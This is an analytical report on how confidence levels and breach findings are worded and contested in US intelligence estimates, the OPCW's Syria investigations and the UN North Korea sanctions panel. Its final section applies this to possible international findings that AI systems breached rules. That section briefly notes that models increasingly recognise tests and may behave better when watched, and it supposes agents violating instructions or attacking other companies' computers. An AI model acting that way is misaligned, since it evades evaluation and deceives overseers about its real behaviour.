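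| Level | Judgment |
|---|---|
| High | Iraq is continuing, and in some areas expanding, its banned weapons programmes |
| High | US intelligence is not detecting portions of these programmes |
| High | Iraq possesses banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles |
| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 |
| Low | When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda |

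After American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, they found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. One wrong judgment does not discredit a confidence level, because "high confidence" allows for some errors. But in July 2004 the Senate committee found that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*.

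The judgment about undetected programmes shows how the reasoning went wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered programmes that Iraq had hidden, so it was sensible to suspect concealment again. But an analyst who is highly confident that hidden programmes exist can explain away every search that finds nothing. Such a judgment needs strong evidence of its own, and the agencies acknowledged in the estimate that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes.

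The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 briefing for Congress, describes two other faults that the Senate committee found. One was groupthink, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as conclusive. The other was layering, in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the old doubts forward. Those doubts can add up. Suppose a conclusion depends on three steps, each with a 75% chance of being right if the previous one is, and nothing else supports it. Each step is "likely" on the present US scale, but the conclusion has only a 42% chance of being right, which is "unlikely" on the same scale.

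The estimate printed dissents, the best of which concerned nuclear weapons. Most agencies thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, citing its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose experts knew most about centrifuges, thought that the tubes were probably for something else but still agreed that the programme had restarted. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes but concluded that, without them, the evidence did not make a compelling case that the programme had restarted.

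Counting agencies gave a misleading impression of the support for the nuclear finding, because the Energy Department counted towards the majority although it rejected what the State Department's bureau considered the central argument. If the estimate had listed each agency's confidence in each step, a reader could have seen that the Energy Department, the best-qualified agency, did not believe the step about the tubes. Similarly, the Air Force, which knew a good deal about unmanned aircraft, dissented because it doubted that Iraq was developing its new ones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons.

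Some warnings were also hard to find. The main text reported that Iraq was vigorously trying to obtain uranium ore and included a foreign report of a deal with Niger. The State Department's bureau called the claims about uranium from Africa "highly dubious", but only in an annex some 60 pages later. In an earlier dispute that Kent saw, a dissenter wanted his full footnote at the front in case readers went no further. The chair made him shorten the footnote and put the rest of his argument in the body of the paper.

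The State Department's bureau recorded no comparable dissent from the judgments on chemical and biological weapons, which were the ones made with high confidence. Printed dissent can warn readers only where some agency disagrees. The agreement of many agencies also provided less support than it seemed to. If they all had the same reports, as Kent says they did in his day, their agreement showed that those reports persuaded many people but did not make the reports any better.

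The wording changed again after the agencies had finished coordinating the estimate, so the negotiators had no part in this change. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA released a public paper based on the estimate. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The Senate committee's chapter *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate* shows that the public text dropped the first three words. This turned a judgment into a statement of fact. Carnegie Endowment (2004) found the differences between the two versions striking and called them a misrepresentation of intelligence by the intelligence agencies.

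Britain made much the same mistake with a different procedure. Its Joint Intelligence Committee brings the heads of the intelligence agencies together with senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. They agree on assessments by consensus, without the dissenting footnotes customary in American assessments. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier based on the committee's work. Lord Butler's official review found in 2004 that the dossier had not made the committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. The text released to the American public also sounded more certain than the original assessment, so neither printed dissent nor consensus ensures that the public sees the agreed confidence level if officials can rewrite the finding for publication.

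### What an agency means by "moderate"

The 2002 estimate used confidence levels without explaining them. This was common at the time, according to the National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released. Agencies had experimented for decades without settling on a method. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for a judgment's probability and letters for confidence in its sources, then dropped the idea. Even Kent's well-known article on words for probability did not discuss confidence.

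After the Iraq intelligence failure, Congress required analysts to express uncertainty properly. The National Intelligence Council began to print definitions of confidence levels in its estimates. High confidence generally meant good information or a question that allowed a solid judgment. Moderate confidence meant credible information that was not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher level. Low confidence meant questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information. But Directive 203 did not adopt these definitions, and the agencies developed their own criteria.

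The university's paper describes how the confusion persisted through several attempts to end it. In 2013, after complaints from senior officials, the official in charge of integrating the agencies' work issued the rule that keeps probability and confidence in separate sentences. The rule became part of the directive in 2015, but agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in December 2018. Better wording may not be enough, according to the paper, because much the same factors determine both how probable a judgment is and how much confidence it deserves.

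It therefore leaves open whether agencies should define the levels more clearly, rebuild the method behind them, replace them or do nothing. Clearer definitions would be the easiest change and would help anyone comparing agencies. If one agency prints "high" and another "moderate", a reader can't tell whether they disagree about the evidence or agree about it but use different criteria.

### Russia, 2017: two levels for one judgment

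In December 2016 President Obama ordered an assessment of Russian interference in that year's presidential election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wrote it together, and the public version appeared on 6 January 2017. It was quicker and narrower than a National Intelligence Estimate. All three agencies had high confidence that President Putin had ordered an influence campaign and that he had developed a preference for Donald Trump. They also agreed that he had aspired to help Trump's chances when possible by discrediting Hillary Clinton, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment while the NSA had moderate confidence.

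The assessment printed both confidence levels, whereas an IPCC plenary would have had to settle on one or none. Readers could see that this judgment was weaker than the ones around it and which agency thought so, but the public version did not explain why.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the assessment and published its conclusions in April 2020. It found the work coherent and well constructed, and it considered the split a reasonable disagreement that the agencies had debated openly. Analysts told the committee that they had faced no political pressure to reach particular conclusions. The committee's endorsement carries more weight because Republicans led the committee and the finding was unwelcome to a Republican president.

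Two reviews released in July 2025 were more critical. The CIA's review, produced under its new director, John Ratcliffe, did not overturn the finding that Russia had interfered, but argued that the evidence for the "aspired" judgment did not justify high confidence. It attributed this to a rushed timetable, tight restrictions on who could see the intelligence, and unusually close involvement by the agency heads. It also disclosed that two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia had wanted the judgment removed because they thought it weakly supported and unnecessary. Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee finished the other review in 2020, and Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, declassified it. That review argued that the judgment relied on an unclear fragment of a sentence in a single report.

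Ratcliffe and Gabbard both served the president whose election was at issue, and their reviews suited him, which is a reason to check their claims but only weak evidence that they are false. If the judgment depended mainly on one unclear report, the NSA chose the better level, because the National Intelligence Council's definition assigns "moderate" to credible information without enough corroboration. The Senate committee, which also examined the intelligence, thought either level was defensible. The dispute is therefore over one step on the scale for one judgment, and the original readers already knew the agencies disagreed about it.

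They did not know about the two CIA managers. The right to dissent belongs to agencies, so a disagreement inside an agency goes unrecorded once its head chooses a confidence level. Kent noticed the same problem in his own day, when some knowledgeable CIA officers disliked parts of the estimates but could not record their dissent in a footnote. A published split between agencies can therefore understate how divided the experts are.

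### COVID-19: agencies that did not converge

A summary published in August 2021 reported that US intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection had most likely come from an animal. One agency, later identified as the FBI, judged with moderate confidence that it had most likely come from a laboratory incident. Analysts at three others could not choose between the two explanations.

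The five that favoured an animal origin did so with low confidence, meaning that they had little to go on and one good document could have changed their minds, so the five-to-one split should not be read as a vote for that explanation. The Energy Department moved to the laboratory explanation in 2023 and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence. The CIA announced its change days after Ratcliffe, who had long favoured that explanation, became director. But his predecessor had ordered the review, and officials said that the change came from a new look at existing intelligence. Under a consensus rule, the agencies would probably have said that both explanations remained possible. That would have been true, but readers would not have learned which agencies leaned which way, or how weakly.

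### Venezuela, 2025: pressure from above

When agencies bargain with each other, each has its own analysts and can protect itself by dissenting if it loses. But a political superior can ask for a different answer without offering any evidence, and an analyst who refuses may lose her job. Dissent also gives an agency little protection from the director, who controls the text and whom the president can dismiss at will.

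Pressure that comes through a single agency tends to show up as a dissent. In Kent's time, the State Department's intelligence officers had to consult its policy desks about draft estimates, and they sometimes came to meetings to defend a policy. When they lost, they dissented, and the main text did not change. In 1962 Roger Hilsman, the department's intelligence chief, wanted to withdraw an estimate on Laos because he thought a remark by President Kennedy had made it irrelevant and perhaps offensive to the president. He threatened to get an order from the White House. The chair told him he could dissent, and Hilsman dissented from the entire paper in almost 1,000 words.

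In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport people his government accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. His proclamation claimed that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The intelligence agencies had concluded otherwise in February, and newspapers reported their conclusion. Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked for a new assessment. In an email that the *New York Times* later published, he told analysts to do "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or Trump.

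The National Intelligence Council's new memorandum, dated 7 April and released in May under the Freedom of Information Act, kept the main conclusion that the Maduro government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its movement to or operations in the United States. The FBI agreed in part, but assessed that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate to the United States. The request therefore did not reverse the finding. It is harder to tell whether it changed the supporting sentences or their emphasis without comparing the successive drafts.

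A superior may properly ask analysts to look again. Webster defended review by senior officials because they often bring a broader view, and he thought their criticism need not be political. Joe Kent's email would have been ordinary criticism if it had cited a report that the analysts had missed. His stated reason was the political use of the document, a concern that no new evidence about Venezuela could have resolved. In May Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy. Her office said the dismissals were part of an effort to end the politicisation of intelligence.

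The Belfer Center noted in 2009 that Congress and independent commissions had investigated politicisation many times and had never found evidence that analysts had engaged in it. That finding does not cover the officials above them.

Webster's 1987 reforms changed the director's role. He stopped approving drafts before the agencies had coordinated them, and he saved his own comments for the board, where the other chiefs could answer them. He also told the officers who chaired coordination meetings not to end an argument by saying that the director or a cabinet secretary had a special interest in it. Under these rules, a director can still insist on his own wording, but only in front of people who can print their disagreement. Joe Kent emailed his request to analysts who worked for his own chief and could not object in a footnote.

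## Who may change the wording of a breach finding: chemical weapons and sanctions

Iraq, Russia and Venezuela had no say in how US agencies worded their findings about them. In an international organisation, the government accused of a breach is often a member, with a seat at the meetings and allies who can vote. It also has more at stake than an IPCC delegation, because a breach finding names it. How far it can change the wording depends on what members must approve. Members vote only on how to respond to the findings of the team that investigates chemical attacks in Syria, whereas they also had to agree to publish the reports of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

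### How the chemical weapons team reaches a finding

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty. All member states meet in its Conference, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. A Director-General heads its staff, the Technical Secretariat.

At first, a joint OPCW–UN body created by the Security Council named the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of that body's mandate in late 2017. The following June, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), a decision by the conference of OPCW member states, gave the task to the OPCW's Secretariat, where no single state has a veto. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), 82 states voted for the decision and 24 against. Kazakhstan,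 Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi had each proposed an amendment, and every amendment lost by more than 50 votes.

The Secretariat then set up the Investigation and Identification Team. Under the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the team answers to the Director-General and may not seek or accept instructions from any government. It investigates only attacks in which a separate fact-finding mission has determined that someone used, or probably used, chemical weapons. It cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence.

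The team names a perpetrator only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the party was involved. Its first report, OPCW (2020), defines this as a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, that would allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that the party was involved. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply the same wording when they decide whether to issue an arrest warrant, so the standard requires much less evidence than a conviction does. The team attaches no probability to it. The 2018 mandate specified no standard, so the Secretariat chose one. In its 2019 note, the Secretariat wrote "suspect" instead of "believe". The change probably made little difference, because the team considers its standard akin to the "reasonable suspicion" that some other inquiries use.

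With only one standard, no government can ask for a finding to be lowered from "high" to "medium" confidence, whereas nuclear safeguards conclusions come in a weaker and a stronger form. A claim either meets the standard or the team reports that it does not. In its first report, for example, the team judged that such attacks happened only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, but it could not establish the specific chain of command. But a finding that barely meets the standard looks the same as one with overwhelming support. The team partly made up for this by calling its conclusions the only ones it could reasonably reach from the information as a whole.

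### The Ltamenah report and the votes that followed

The first report covered three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that Syrian air force planes dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital on 25 March. Together the attacks affected at least 106 people. Syria did not let the team in, so the team relied on interviews, laboratory results, munition remnants, expert advice, and material from the fact-finding mission and governments.

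The Secretariat issued the report under its own name on 8 April 2020. The mandate required it to send its reports to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration", but neither had to approve them. Governments could give the team information while it worked, but the mandate did not let them amend the text. The team had no authority to make a final finding that Syria had violated the Convention, which was a matter for the member states. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, made the same distinction when the team blamed the Syrian air force for an attack on the town of Douma. He said in a press release from the OPCW (2023) that the world now knew the facts and that it was "up to the international community to take action".

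In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) gives the vote as 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of the three. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021).

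Each decision needed a two-thirds majority. The Conference counts only votes for and against, while the Council counts all its members, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, supplies the number of abstentions for 2018:

| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes for and against | Share including abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
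| Conference creates the mandate, 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 62% |
| Council sets the 90-day deadline, 2020 | 29 | 3 | 9 | 91% | 71% |
| Conference suspends Syria's rights, 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |

The Council's decision passed with one more vote than it needed. Both Conference decisions would have failed if abstentions had counted there, as they did in the Council. The rule for counting abstentions therefore mattered more than the number of governments that voted against.

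Supporters of the finding made it sound more certain. In its suspension decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the OPCW Conference copied the team's three findings word for word and kept "reasonable grounds to believe". Two paragraphs later, it declared that Syria's use of these weapons "by direct implication, establishes" that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. That is true if Syria carried out the attacks, since a state that has given up its chemical weapons cannot drop sarin. But the conclusion can be no more certain than the finding it rests on, and the Conference stated it without the qualification. The CIA's public paper on Iraq lost "We judge" in much the same way. Readers of the Syrian decision could at least compare it with the team's original report, which was already public.

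(The Conference had used almost the same sentence about earlier attacks in 2018, so the drafters may simply have copied it.)

The Council's demands also assumed that the finding was right. If Syria had not carried out the attacks, it could not have declared where it made the weapons for them, so its failure to do so would not be further evidence against it. The gaps in Syria's original declaration were a better ground for action, because the Secretariat had found them separately.

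### The case against the team

Russia and its allies could not edit the report, so they challenged the team's right to exist. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a group of experts to consider whether the Convention allowed the OPCW to assign responsibility for attacks. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* reports that the members rejected the proposal 82 to 30. At the same meeting they approved a budget that included money for the team, reportedly $2.4 million. Rejecting the budget could have stopped the team's work without changing its findings.

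Iran still called the mandate illegal after the suspension, in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) to the OPCW's Conference. Al-Bab counters that nothing in the Convention forbids the OPCW to assign responsibility, and that one of the Convention's annexes requires inspectors to report information that might help identify a weapon's origin. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a duty to report where a weapon came from is narrower than a power to name who used it. The members settled the question by voting, which gave the team its authority but did not persuade the losing side.

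Russia also objected to settling such matters by vote. *Statement by the Delegation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW* (2021) called the suspension "truly a black day" for the OPCW. Russia later told the Security Council that the decision had broken with a long practice of consensus, according to a United Nations meeting summary. The Convention favors consensus but provides for a vote when consensus fails, as it had here; under a strict consensus rule, Syria could have prevented its own suspension.

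The objections to the evidence are more serious. The team had not visited Ltamenah, and it relied partly on information from other governments, some of them hostile to the Syrian government. In a statement circulated by the OPCW (2021), the European Union complained of more than seven years of Syrian non-cooperation. If investigators could make no finding without a site visit, any accused government could block a finding by refusing them entry. But the refusal still leaves a gap in the evidence, and the team was right to record it in its report's summary.

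In another challenge, Maxim Grigoriev, head of the Foundation for the Study of Democracy, cited more than 300 local witnesses as proof that nobody had used chemical weapons in Douma in April 2018 (United Nations, 2020). He was challenging the fact-finding mission, but if he was right, the team had no attack to attribute. Physical evidence matters more than the number of witnesses in such a dispute, because people living under the accused government may not be free to speak, and people who have fled it may want to see it blamed. The team spent two years on Douma and tested several scenarios before it blamed the Syrian air force.

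After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave the team full access to the country for the first time, along with official documents. In its fifth report, OPCW (2026), the team applied the same standard to a 2016 attack on the town of Kafr Zeita and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder. It found no concrete information to support the former government's position. This is some evidence that the team's earlier findings did not result from its lack of full access, though the report concerned a different attack, and the new government had reason to welcome a finding against the old one.

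Syria regained its rights through a decision the OPCW Executive Council adopted on 9 July 2026, without getting a report rewritten. Qatar drafted the decision and 66 states co-sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

### What Russia changed in the North Korea report

The Secretary-General appointed the eight members of the UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea. The panel was set up in 2009 to help a committee that oversees the sanctions, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. All 15 members of the Security Council sit on that committee. The panel wrote its own reports, but Council members had to agree by consensus to publish them, as Arab News' *US accuses Russia of covering up breaches of N.Korea sanctions* explains.

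In August 2018 the panel submitted a report on continuing sanctions breaches, and Russia stopped its release. Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, told reporters that his government disagreed with "certain elements of the report" and was concerned about leaks, according to Sputnik's *Russia Vetoes UN Security Council Report on North Korea* (2018). A diplomatic source cited in DW's *Russia stops release of UN North Korea report* said Russia disputed the finding that North Korea had exceeded its 2018 limit on oil imports. An AFP story on SpaceWar reports that Russia had also blocked an American request for sanctions on two Russian shipping companies and six of their ships over oil deliveries to the North.

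The panel then amended the report. A diplomat cited in The Moscow Times' *US Accuses Russia of Covering Up Breaches of N.Korea Sanctions* says the new version left out some references to Russians accused of breaching the sanctions. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador, said that Russia had threatened to block the report's release unless the panel hid the evidence against Russia. "To our deep regret, the panel agreed," she told the Security Council, Voice of America (2018) reported. She called on the panel to release the original, and the United States refused to allow publication of the amended version.

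Nebenzia confirmed that Russia had put the report on hold because of its content, and the United States confirmed that it had blocked the second version. But the evidence that references to Russians were removed comes from Haley and unnamed diplomats, and neither Russia's mission nor the panel's chair immediately answered reporters' questions. Both versions were unpublished that September, so outsiders could not check how many references had been removed, or whether the panel had also softened its finding on oil.

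Russia may have had an honest objection to the oil finding, but the panel could have corrected the estimate or printed the objection beside it. Any total for smuggled oil has to be an estimate because smugglers do not declare their cargo, and experts can reasonably disagree about it. Haley also acknowledged that the United States, the other party to the dispute, had given the panel evidence of Russian breaches. Karen Pierce, the British ambassador, called a meeting to find out exactly what Russia objected to, and stressed that the panel was independent.

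The panel was independent, so it controlled its wording, but it did not control publication. Russia could therefore offer it a choice between a complete report that nobody outside the Council would officially see and a published report with some names missing. If most of the findings had nothing to do with Russians, the experts could reasonably decide to drop a few names to get the rest published. The concession did not get the report published, because the United States could block publication too. The deadlock in Brussels removed only a confidence level from the summary, but here each side could block the whole report, and neither version came out.

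### How the panel ended

The panel depended on the Security Council to renew its mandate each year, and even governments that wanted to save it were prepared to keep some of its findings from the public. In March 2024 the United States proposed another year, with concessions already in the draft. *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal of the 1718 Committee Panel* (2024), from Malta's mission to the United Nations, lists a link to wider discussions on the sanctions and a provision on confidentiality. A United Nations summary indicates that, under this provision, the panel's midterm report would be confidential. Russia had blocked the same kind of report in 2018.

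The Council postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March for more negotiations, but these seem not to have produced a revised text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Despite the earlier concessions, Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The veto ended the monitoring but left the sanctions in place, Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

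Nebenzia argued that the panel added nothing of value and had been reduced to playing along with the West, according to China Daily (2024). In their *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Japan's mission to the United Nations, 2024), the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and the UK replied that Russia wanted to silence independent investigations of breaches by North Korea and by Russia itself. Western governments also accused Russia of protecting its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine.

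Russia's condition for renewing the panel weakens its complaint that the experts were biased. Russia demanded a fundamental review of the sanctions, Jiji Press reported, which would not have made the panel more impartial. To address bias, it could have asked for different experts or stricter rules of evidence.

### Where the political fight goes

The two bodies differ less in the independence of their experts than in what a single government can block:

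| | Chemical weapons team | North Korea panel |
|---|---|---|
| Can the accused or its ally block the wording? | No, though it can withhold evidence | Not formally, but Russia reportedly obtained changes by holding up the report |
| Can it block publication? | No, the Secretariat issues the report | Yes, any Council member can |
| Can it end the body? | Not alone | Yes, if it has a veto |
| Where does the fight go? | To the mandate, the budget and the votes on penalties | To publication, confidentiality and the yearly renewal |

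Russia's opposition to the Syrian investigations is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between a veto and a two-thirds voting rule. Russia ended the joint OPCW–UN body with its Security Council veto. When OPCW members gave much the same job to the organisation's Secretariat, Russia needed more than a third of the states voting for or against to block them, and it never had that many.

That protection depends on how many governments support the accused state. The suspension of Syria's rights would have failed if 29 of the 34 abstaining governments had voted against it. A state that could offer more trade or aid than Syria might have won those votes.

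## Whether states would bargain over confidence in an AI breach finding

Two international expert groups already assess AI for governments, and governments do not approve the wording of either group's reports. But neither group is allowed to find that a state or company broke a rule, so no government has yet had a reason to fight over the wording of a finding against it.

### Two AI assessments that states do not approve

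The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for three years. The General Assembly's founding resolution for the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two to share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel summarises existing research in one report a year. Its co-chairs hear governments' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution has no step at which governments approve a draft. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

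Governments disagreed about how independent the UN's AI panel should be. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Countries that build few AI systems may simply have wanted a voice in a body that would advise everyone, so the request doesn't show that they wanted softer findings.

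Governments have some indirect influence. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members, the panel depends partly on voluntary contributions, and in 2027 the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues on its present terms. Russia ended the North Korea sanctions panel by vetoing its renewal in the Security Council, but no state has a veto in the General Assembly.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). In the preliminary report, the panel claims full discretion over the content and describes the text as a "broad consensus" that members need not endorse in every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The report has no scale of confidence levels. It conveys uncertainty through ordinary words such as "may" and "likely", ranges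 of forecasts, and a list of questions on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how AI will affect jobs.

The experts still had to negotiate with each other. At the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and "the most negotiation", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. She described the result as the minimum that all members agreed on, and her description goes further than the report's own disclaimer. A group that looks for its common minimum may understate a risk, as a plenary may, and outsiders cannot see where that happened without confidence levels.

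Ressa's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said at the same event that the panel leaves policy to governments because mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the UK commissioned from him after a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition, which gave the chair the final decision on the content, "including wording in the final version". Experts nominated by governments commented on drafts, and if they could not agree, he decided. Those who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. This is close to Sherman Kent's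 rule for American intelligence estimates.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gives the whole writing team joint discretion over the content. It describes the contribution of the nominees, who came from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, as "technical feedback only". The executive summary again expresses uncertainty in ordinary words. For example, it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI.

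Neither body's mandate covers breach findings. The safety report synthesises research and does not recommend policies. The UN panel cannot set or enforce rules, and it must leave out military uses of AI, so a ban on autonomous weapons would be outside its remit.

States have therefore let experts write freely about AI when no state is accused, but this is only weak evidence of how they would treat a breach finding. A government could lose far more if experts write that one of its companies released an agent that violated instructions in breach of a treaty than if they write that AI agents sometimes violate instructions. Even the general assessments met resistance. The United States objected to how the UN panel was chosen and said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes, the Inquirer reported.

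### A proposal to let states amend the text

Before the General Assembly settled on its resolution, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a larger role for states. It describes a scientific panel rather than a body that would judge red lines, but it specifies who could change a sentence, so its rules can be applied to a breach finding.

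A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to governments or industry would write the annual report. A council of 40 states would then approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The experts' text would be the default. If all 40 states voted, these would be the numbers needed:

| Action | States needed |
|---|---|
| Add a footnote of dissent | 1 |
| Change the experts' wording | 27 |
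| Stop a change to the wording | 14 |
| Refuse to approve the report | 14 |

Under consensus, an accused state could weaken a finding alone, but under these rules it could only dissent in a footnote, under its own name. However, a state with 13 allies could refuse to approve the report unless the sentence was softened. Changing the wording by vote would take twice as many states.

Under the proposal, the smaller groups of experts under the committee would publish their reports as preliminary drafts before the committee reviewed them, so readers could see whether the wording changed in the final version. But Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries to sit automatically on the council, which would approve the list of experts. The governments most likely to be accused of a breach would therefore help choose the people who judged the accusation.

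Morse and colleagues argue that member states' support would give a report more publicity and more effect on policy. They also chose a two-thirds vote partly because AI moves too fast for the IPCC's methods. Both reasons make sense for a yearly review of research. They are less persuasive for a breach finding, because a vote of 27 governments cannot show that a company's system did what the finding says. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

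### What would push states to bargain

The states most likely to be accused of a breach would probably help negotiate the finding. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A body that judged whether AI red lines had been crossed would need both countries as members, because it could do little about the most capable systems without them. Yet they would have the most to lose from its findings. A company would have no vote, but its home government might defend it as a national asset, even if that government had failed to supervise it.

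Most other governments would struggle to judge such a dispute themselves. According to the UN panel's report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A delegation that cannot assess the evidence will tend to side with an ally. The experts may also have interests to declare. Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

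China was prepared to hold up a whole IPCC summary over a confidence level, even though no IPCC confidence level triggers a penalty. States would have far more reason to bargain if one did. Suppose a treaty imposed a fine of $10 billion at "high confidence" and nothing at "medium". An accused state that saw a 30% chance of getting the level lowered would save $3 billion on average by trying, assuming the attempt had no other downside. The accuser would have a similar reason to try to raise a "medium" finding to "high".

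Secret evidence would make the argument over confidence harder to settle. According to the UN panel, developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A company under investigation could therefore withhold the records that would decide the case, much as Syria kept chemical weapons investigators out. An accusing government might rely on intercepted messages that it would not share. Other delegations would then have a legitimate reason to ask for a lower confidence level, and it would be hard to tell whether they doubted the evidence or were doing the accused a favour.

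The experts would also lack the IPCC authors' best defence, which is to point to a chapter and the published studies behind it. A breach finding might concern something that happened last month, too recently for studies to have been published. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for a report that appeared in February 2026, and they still found that evidence about AI's risks was slow to emerge. Investigators of a breach would have to gather most of the evidence themselves, so a delegation that distrusted them could dismiss the evidence too.

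Finally, if each of the leading AI powers faced a pending finding, they might agree to keep the wording of both vague. But a government that expects to accuse its rival needs others to believe the findings, and editing the ones about itself makes them all less credible. Its choice probably depends on whether it expects to be the accuser or the accused more often.

### What tests and logs can settle

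Some facts about AI systems are unusually easy to check because investigators can run the same model again, whereas they cannot repeat a chemical attack. If a model breaks a rule in 40 of 1,000 test runs, they can report a rate of 4%, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. A delegation that doubts the figure can ask for another 1,000 runs. Delegates would have little room to negotiate over the result unless they disputed the test's design.

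A test that finds no violations is weaker evidence than one that finds a violation. If a model behaves well in 300 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a system that handles a million requests a day, that could mean 10,000 violations daily. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. If a test does find a violation, the accused company could still reply that the testers provoked it with an artificial task.

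Tests also show only what a model tends to do. To learn what it did on a particular day, investigators need logs (automatic records of its actions), and they need to know that nobody has altered them. If an AI system attacks another company's computers, both companies may hold logs that investigators can check against each other. But a company that secretly trains a prohibited system may hold the only records.

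Good logs would make it much harder to bargain over whether an event occurred, but they would do less to settle who was responsible and whether the prohibition covers what happened. Suppose investigators are 99% sure that an event occurred, 95% sure that the accused was responsible if it did, and 70% sure that the prohibition covers it if both are true. They can then be only 66% sure of a breach. An accurate overall confidence level would be modest even though the facts were almost certain, and a delegation could quote it as if it cast doubt on the facts.

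### Fact and judgment in the Hugging Face incident

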